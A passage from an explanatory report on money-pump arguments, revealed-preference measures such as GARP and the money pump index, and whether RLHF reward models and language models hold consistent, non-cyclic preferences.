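Mr S. could avoid the standard pump by thinking ahead. Suppose he starts as a full professor and knows that the department head will offer him the assistant job, then the associate job, and then his original job back for $25. He can work backwards from the last offer:

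- As an associate professor, he would pay $25 to become a full professor again.
- Accepting the associate job would therefore leave him a full professor with $25 less. He prefers to remain an assistant professor, so he would refuse.
- Accepting the first trade would therefore leave him an assistant professor, which he prefers to his current job.

He accepts the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.

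However, a different series of offers works against someone who reasons this way. The department head first offers to leave Mr S. alone, as a full professor, for $25. If Mr S. refuses, the head will offer to make him an associate professor, and if he refuses that too, an assistant professor. Mr S. knows that he would accept the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between becoming an associate or an assistant professor, and he would choose associate. The first offer is therefore a choice between remaining a full professor with $25 less and becoming an associate professor. He pays the $25, although he could have kept his job for free by refusing every offer.

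According to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, this kind of pump improves on earlier ones. One earlier pump worked against people who plan ahead, but only if they trusted themselves to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. With this kind, accepting an offer ends the series, so Mr S. needs to trust himself only as long as he has made no irrational choice.

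A similar trick works with two options. An agent that holds B and foresees both swaps refuses the first, because it would end up with B and 20 cents less. But suppose the exploiter asks for 10 cents to go away and will otherwise offer A for free. The agent knows that the bonus would make it take A. If it judges final outcomes without the bonus, it pays, because B minus 10 cents is worth $1.10 and A is worth only $1.00. Foresight still limits the loss, since the agent would pay at most 20 cents to avoid the offer, compared with almost $1 per round trip if it didn't look ahead.

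#### Refusing to trade

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that an agent could consider the whole series of offers and remember what it has already done. Mr S. could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan.

Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on how they got there. If Mr S. prefers the assistant job when the last offer comes, sticking to the plan means choosing against his preference. If he changes his preferences so the offer no longer tempts him, he avoids exploitation only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which suggests that they were at fault. He might instead care that he could once have kept his job for free, but Gustafsson regards that as a sunk cost.

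This reply is much less convincing when the preference comes from an order effect. An agent that knows its bonus is only a reaction to the display can ignore it without acting against anything it really wants. But it needs to do so before giving up B. If it swaps B for A and then stops trading, it ends with A and 10 cents less, worth 90 cents in total, while completing the round trip would have left it with $1.00. An agent that has made the mistake of giving up B is therefore right to pay to get it back, as Gustafsson's point about sunk costs implies.

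Refusing every trade would stop the pump, but it is not a good general policy because it would also prevent an agent that starts with A from ever getting B.

#### Redescribing the options

A third defence is that the agent's options are more specific than A and B. The agent with a bonus for new offers values a newly offered B at $1.70, a newly offered A at $1.50, a B it already holds at $1.20 and an A it already holds at $1.00. This ranking has no cycle. If the agent really gets 50 cents of pleasure from each new thing, it has bought two pleasures for 10 cents each, and nobody has exploited it. Similarly, someone who pays to swap a winter coat for a raincoat every spring and to swap back every autumn isn't being exploited.

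Davidson and colleagues made a related proposal in 1955. They considered someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but later prefers z to x. They suggested treating x at the later time as a different option, which removes the cycle.

But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no behaviour counts as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Applying this rule requires judging what people may reasonably care about, as in Sen's example of the polite dinner guest. That judgement is easy for a reply's position on a screen but harder for novelty, which people do enjoy.

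One way to test the defence is to let the agent swap vouchers that entitle it to A or B on a fixed date. Until then, it gets no pleasure from having either option, new or old. If it still pays 10 cents to swap a B voucher for an A voucher, and another 10 cents to swap back, it will end up with the same option as if it had never traded. Unless it enjoys the trading itself, it has wasted 20 cents.

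### Measuring exploitability from purchases

Economists can estimate how much a person could lose to a money pump without running one, if they know what the person bought and at what prices. Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears in two separate weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
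| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

Each week, the shopper could have saved a dollar by buying the other combination. The purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each combination over the other.

The general test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let p·x be the cost of a combination of goods x at prices p. If a person buys x¹ at prices p¹, x¹ is revealed to be at least as good as any x² they could have afforded, that is, any x² for which p¹·x¹ ≥ p¹·x². The preference is strict if x² would have cost less. Under GARP, if a chain of such preferences leads from x¹ to xⁿ, then xⁿ must not be strictly preferred to x¹. The axiom allows indifference, since two purchases can each be revealed at least as good as the other if neither preference is strict. The shopper violates GARP with only two purchases.

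A pass or a fail doesn't show how serious a violation is. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring it by the money that an exploiter could extract. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains the idea in terms of upgrades. In the first week the shopper paid $5 when the other combination cost $4, so having the preferred combination must have been worth at least $1 extra. The same is true in the second week, with the combinations reversed. An exploiter who sold the shopper both upgrades would make $2. The money pump index divides this by the shopper's total spending:

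[(5 − 4) + (5 − 4)] / (5 + 5) = 20%.

An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, reduces each budget by the same proportion until the violation disappears. If the shopper had $4 each week, 80% of the original $5, the other combination would use up the whole budget, so neither preference would be strict. The index is therefore 0.8, which also amounts to 20% waste.

The two measures can differ greatly when the links in a cycle are unequal. Suppose a person twice spends $100, and could have bought the other combination for $99 the first time and $50 the second. The money pump index adds the two differences and divides by total spending, giving 51/200, or 25.5%. Afriat's index is 0.99, because cutting both budgets by 1% breaks the cycle at its weaker link. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which Afriat's index shows no waste while the money pump index can be arbitrarily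 close to 100%.

They also applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. GARP was violated at least once by 396 of them, but the average index was only about 6% of food spending, or roughly $13 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of that size, since the data omit some coupon discounts. However, their test tends to miss real violations, and the axiom was easy to satisfy in these data. Only three or four of 494 simulated households that divided their budgets at random violated it.

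The index is also hard to compute in full. With 26 shopping periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Kader used sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, and got similar results for the same households.

### Why pairwise judgments give no such figure

These measures don't apply directly to pairwise judgments, because a judgment has no price or budget. When the shopper buys one combination instead of a cheaper one, the difference in cost gives a minimum value for the preference. When a rater picks reply A over reply B, the rater gives up no money, so the preference could be large or tiny. Bradley-Terry scores measure the strength of a preference in log-odds, but the data provide no way to convert those into dollars.

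Some other measures of inconsistency can be calculated without prices. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, describes a proposal by Houtman and Maks to find the largest set of choices that fits a single ranking. For pairwise judgments, this means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. If a rater sees every pair in both orders and picks the same position twice in 30% of pairs, any strict ranking contradicts one judgment in each of those pairs, or at least 15% of all judgments. This percentage measures how inconsistent the rater is, but not how much money they could lose as a result.

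A researcher could express an order effect in money by attaching payments to the replies. Suppose a person values A at $1.00 and B at $1.20, and adds 50 cents to whichever comes first. When A comes first, the researcher must add 30 cents to B to make the person indifferent. When B comes first, the researcher must add 70 cents to A. The two payments total $1, the most that an exploiter could take from the person in one round trip. But the method works only if the person wants the reply, for example because it answers their own question. A paid rater who is judging answers to a stranger's question has no use for either reply, and would probably take whichever came with more money.

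## Do consistency and resistance to money pumps hold for learned rewards?

A program that acts on a reward model might make trades, though a paid rater does not. For example, a shopping assistant might hold one option and receive offers to swap it for others, each for a small fee, accepting whenever its reward model prefers the new option by enough to cover the fee. If the model's preferences depend on display order, two options may be enough to pump the assistant. Otherwise, a pump needs a cycle of at least three. A reward model can be order-invariant without being transitive, so order invariance alone does not rule out money pumps.

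### Three designs for a reward model

A standard reward model scores each reply on its own, so for any fixed prompt its preferences are consistent and resist money pumps. Every trade raises the score of the reply the assistant holds, so no series of trades can return it to the reply it started with.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a design that keeps order invariance but allows cycles. Each reply gets a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, reply i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of choosing i over j are

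s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probability that i beats j doesn't depend on which comes first. If b is 1 for every reply, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But suppose A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), three points spaced evenly around a circle. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, which is a probability of 70%. An assistant that relied on this model would pay to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B.

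On the artificial cyclic examples described earlier, the skew-symmetric model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

A pairwise reward model or AI judge reads both replies together and guarantees neither consistency nor resistance to money pumps. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that developers shuffle the replies during training to reduce the effect of order, but the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Comparing every pair among ten replies also takes 45 runs, or 90 with both orders, whereas a model that processes each reply separately needs ten.

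| Reward model | Order-invariant? | Transitive? | Trades that could pump it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score per reply | Yes | Yes | None |
| Skew-symmetric | Yes | Not always | A cycle of three or more options |
| Pairwise, one order | Not always | Not always | Two options, if each new offer takes the favoured position, or a longer cycle |
| Pairwise, log-odds averaged over both orders | Yes | Not always | A cycle of three or more options |

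As the last row shows, averaging over the two presentation orders gives a pairwise model the same guarantee as a skew-symmetric one. It removes the two-option money pump but doesn't remove any cycles.

Even scoring each option with a single number protects the assistant from money pumps only if it always takes the higher-scoring option. If it chooses at random with the model's probabilities, it will sometimes trade for a lower-scoring option and then pay to trade back. The score also depends on the prompt, so an exploiter who can add a message between offers, such as one that makes price seem more important than quality, may be able to reverse the ranking and money-pump the assistant with two options.

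### A consistent reward from inconsistent judgments

Giving each reply a single score guarantees a consistent ranking, even if the raters' choices were inconsistent. Suppose two-thirds of raters choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C and two-thirds choose C over A. Each reply wins half of its comparisons. The best fit matches each reply's expected number of wins to its actual number, so all three replies get the same score. Raters who flipped coins or found the replies equally good would produce the same scores.

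The cycle shows up only in the loss. The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, which gives an average loss of 0.693, while predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637. A developer who looks only at the scores won't see this difference, and in practice may not know the lowest possible loss.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair of replies is tied, a score can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Representing them only requires that the reply most raters prefer in each pair has the higher score. Without a cycle, a reply's score can be the number of other replies that it beats by majority, just as a single rater's preferences can be scored by counting the replies each one beats.

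Checking sets of three replies is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The requirement is deliberately weak, since it ignores the size of each majority. A cycle that violates it therefore rules out every single-score model, including Bradley-Terry.

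When a cycle exists, the fitted scores can depend on how many judgments the developer collects for each pair. With the same two-thirds majorities, but 200 judgments of A against B and 100 of each of the other two pairs, the best fit puts A 0.27 above B, with C halfway between them. The model predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, although two-thirds of raters prefer C. A developer who saw these scores would conclude that A was the best reply, but A scores highest only because raters compared it with B more often than they compared the other pairs.

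### Does the score follow the majority?

Even without cycles, the Bradley-Terry fit may not find a score that agrees with every majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour appears in ten comparisons, two per person.

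| Colour | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

Three out of five people rank blue first, and blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Yet red gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

This is because the fit ranks options by their total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in 2024 for scores that can take any value. It follows because the fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. If every pair has the same number of judgments, an option with a higher score has more expected wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

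Red's victory could be a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five put blue last. The result's dependence on green is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding green reverses the order, even though nobody ranks it first, because red beats green five times and blue beats it only three times. A developer who included more replies like green in the comparisons would raise the scores of replies like red.

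Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated judgments. The model trained by RLHF almost always answered blue when red and blue were the only options, but almost always answered red when green was added.

#### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) reports worse failures when the score is a weighted sum of a reply's features. It proves that fitting such a score with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate two properties. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. Pareto optimality requires only that A rank above B if everyone prefers A to B.

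It may seem strange that a reward model could overrule a unanimous preference. A simple example shows how. Suppose that 60% of raters value each unit of detail at 2 points and each unit of warmth at −1, while the other 40% value detail at −1 and warmth at 2. The training data consist mostly of two kinds of pairs:

- In some pairs, one reply has ten more units of detail and the same warmth. The more detailed reply wins 60% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.41 and the fitted weight is 0.04 per unit.
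- In the others, one reply has one more unit of warmth and the same detail. The warmer reply wins 40% of the time, so the fitted weight on warmth is −0.41.

If reply A has one more unit of detail and one more of warmth than reply B, every rater values A one point higher. But the reward model scores A 0.37 lower than B, because it has to use the same two weights for every pair.

This example has few comparisons of A with B, but Ge and colleagues prove that the failures can occur even when every pair has the same number of judgments. A model free to give each reply any score would satisfy Pareto optimality, but it couldn't score a new reply, which is why developers use features. The theorem covers models that learn only the weights on fixed features. Developers often train the whole network, which can change the features too, so the theorem gives reason for concern about real reward models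 but doesn't prove that they fail.

### When each pair has only one label

RLHF can ignore majorities, yet it works well in practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute this to developers usually paying for only one judgment per pair. They prove that if exactly one person judges each pair of replies to a prompt, the fitted scores satisfy pairwise majority consistency, and a reply that beats every other reply gets the highest score.

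With one judgment per pair, each win rate is either 0 or 1, so a reply's Borda count is the number of opponents it beats. If the judgments form a ranking, the top reply beats every other, the next beats all but one, and so on, so the Borda counts give the same ranking.

But the "majority" in this theorem is a single person. Suppose that one of the five people, chosen at random each time, judges each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60% chance of beating red and a 60% chance of beating green. The judgments then put blue first in only 36% of cases, although it would win a vote against either rival. They put red first in 40% and form a cycle in 24%. When there is no cycle, the fitted scores agree perfectly with the recorded judgments. The theorem shows that RLHF can be faithful to its data, but one judgment per pair may not represent the people who might have given it.

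When each pair has several judgments, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice and then fitting the usual model. In the colour example, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest score. If every rater ranks all the replies and scores can take any value, this method satisfies majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

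A drawback of taking the majority is that a vote of three to two counts as much as a vote of five to nothing. This makes balanced display order more important. If judges mildly favour the first position, a reply that is always shown first gains only a small false advantage in an ordinary fit. With a majority taken over many votes, that reply would almost always be recorded as the clear winner, even against an equally good one.

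### Cycles that a reward model can't see

A reward model may also avoid a cycle because it loses information that distinguishes the replies. It converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from that list, so two replies with the same embedding must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a model's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible) into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the embedding omits differences between replies. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible in the embedding but that no single score can fit.

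In their example, two-thirds majorities prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reply A is short, B is formal, and C is both. An embedding that records only length can't distinguish A from C, so it merges B's loss to A with B's win over C, which average to 50%. This hides the cycle, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. An embedding that records both features distinguishes all three replies, but no scores can fit these majorities, because score differences around a cycle must add up to zero and the log-odds here add up to 2.08. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

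Preferences that look easy to fit through a coarse embedding are therefore not evidence that raters were consistent. In tests on simulated judgments, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed. Dong and colleagues also report that the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding detail can't raise the lowest achievable sum, because a model can ignore the extra detail, so this result isn't a general reason to prefer coarse embeddings. It probably reflects how they fitted the rewards.

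### Replacing the score with a mixed policy

Some researchers avoid the problem by not giving each reply a single score. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for producing each reply, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if it can choose among replies at random. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and in game theory it is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a reply and the raters' preferences decide who wins.

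For the cycle with two-thirds majorities, the solution is to produce A, B and C each a third of the time. Against an opponent who always produces A, this policy wins half the time when it also produces A, a third of the time when it produces B, and two-thirds of the time when it produces C. The average is 50%, and it is also 50% against an opponent who always produces B or always produces C.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this case with three colours. The model trained to approximate a maximal lottery gave each colour about 33% of the time, while the model trained by RLHF gave green every time, although the preferences did not favour green. Noise in training can give one option a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning then concentrates the model's choices on that option unless a penalty prevents it.

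A maximal lottery is hard to beat, but its probabilities don't measure how much people like each reply. In the earlier example, ten raters chose A over B by 8 to 2, B over C by 7 to 3, and C over A by 6 to 4. All three ranking methods put A first, but the maximal lottery produces A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time. Each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C appears most often because A beats B by the largest margin.

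Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a maximal lottery always produces the same reply if and only if that reply beats every other; otherwise it mixes replies. In the five-person example, it always answers blue, so the two people who put blue last get their last choice. If one reply beats all the others, a cycle among the others doesn't change the result.

#### Training without a score

Swamy and colleagues prove that this policy can be found by training one language model instead of training two against each other, which is often unstable. The model produces several replies to the same prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each reply's reward is the share of the others it beats. This reward is a number, but it depends on the other replies and changes as the model improves. In simulated movement tasks, this method learned from fewer samples than training with a reward model.

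The proof assumes that swapping two replies exactly reverses the judge's preference. Many AI judges don't satisfy this, though averaging the judgments from both orders would enforce it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a related assumption, that people who are indifferent choose either option equally often. They consider this reasonable if the display order is random.

#### Could anyone pump a mixed policy?

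A chatbot that draws one reply at random and sends it has nothing to trade, so it can't be money-pumped. Suppose instead that the shopping assistant faces the cycle with two-thirds majorities and holds a lottery ticket that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. The assistant won't pay to swap the ticket for any single option or any other lottery over them, because none beats the ticket more than half the time.

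That protection ends when the lottery is drawn. Suppose the assistant gets A, when two-thirds of raters prefer C to A. An exploiter can then take the assistant around the whole cycle by offering C, then B, then A, each for a fee. Applying the maximal lottery to each offer doesn't prevent this, because with only two options it always picks the one the majority prefers, so the assistant would accept every trade.

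Mixing therefore solves the problem of choosing from the whole menu, but it doesn't remove the cyclic preferences. To avoid the pump, the assistant has to treat the first draw as final, much as Mr S. plans to refuse every offer. This may be easier to justify for the assistant than for Mr S., because its cycle can come from combining the consistent rankings of different people. Declining a trade then doesn't go against a preference of its own.

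### Separating rankings from cycles

Another approach is to keep a score and add a separate term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds of choosing i over j as

r(i) − r(j) + s(i, j),

where r is an ordinary score and s is a skew-symmetric term like the one described earlier. Their motivation is a weakness of the skew-symmetric model when it has to represent a cycle and a reply that beats everything in the cycle. With two numbers per reply, this is impossible. On the circle, a reply beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle always stretch further than that. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length some cycles still leave no room for an overall winner. Adding a score solves the problem, because the winner can simply have a very high one.

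The split also shows when a cycle is strong enough for a pump. Suppose the cyclic term favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 0.87 each, and the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The log-odds are 1.37 for A over B and for B over C, but −0.13 for C over A, so A beats C and there's no cycle. For a pump to work, the cyclic term has to exceed the drop in score wherever the cycle moves to a lower-scoring option, just as the bonus for a new offer had to exceed the difference in value in the two-option pump.

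A developer could therefore use the full model to predict raters' choices and only the score to decide on trades. The assistant would then be safe from money pumps at a fixed prompt but would sometimes go against a majority of raters.

The measured benefits are modest. On RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, the combined model outperformed both a Bradley-Terry model and a purely skew-symmetric one, with a gain of 1.23% when built on Gemma-2B-it. It did especially well on questions with several equally good answers. A more flexible model could gain this much even if human preferences are not strongly cyclic.

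### Tests of trained models

A reward model's guarantees of consistency don't carry over to a language model trained on its rewards. When a chatbot chooses between two offers, it reads both in the same prompt, so it works like a pairwise judge even if its training used a single score for each response. Only tests of its choices can show whether they are consistent.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews an early test from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between goods and checked its choices against GARP. Afriat's efficiency index averaged over 0.997 (less than 0.3% waste) in each of four areas, including risk and food, which was higher than people scored in similar experiments. But the test used few budgets and only two goods per problem, so it could have missed inconsistencies that more goods or budgets would reveal. It also gives no evidence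 about order effects in pairwise choices.

Later tests found more problems. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025 that the intransitive preferences of language models are open to money pumps. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the standard axioms of utility theory, which include completeness and transitivity, though models that wrote longer reasoning did much better. Wen reported in 2025 that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, which matters for an assistant whose prompt changes between trades.

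Andrews also proposes using such tests in training, by penalising a model in proportion to how far its choices depart from an axiom. This would require no human labels, since the tests use only the model's own answers. However, Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible objective.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they picked. The models chose between questions to answer in one experiment and between pieces of professional work in another. The researchers randomised the order of the options and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an order term. Several models had large order effects. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

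This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that capable models have stopped having cyclic preferences. Order effects and random variation also produce cycles, and more capable models may have less of either. The experiments also didn't include a series of trades, so they don't measure how much an exploiter could gain.

No published test appears to compare models trained with a single score to models trained without one. A model trained without a separate reward model may still depend on such a score. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a language model on the judgments themselves, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the method still relies on an implicit difference in reward, and so combines raters' preferences in the same way as a separate reward model. A proper comparison would train one copy of a language model with a reward model and another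 copy by self-play, then offer both the same trades, with each new option shown first in half of them.
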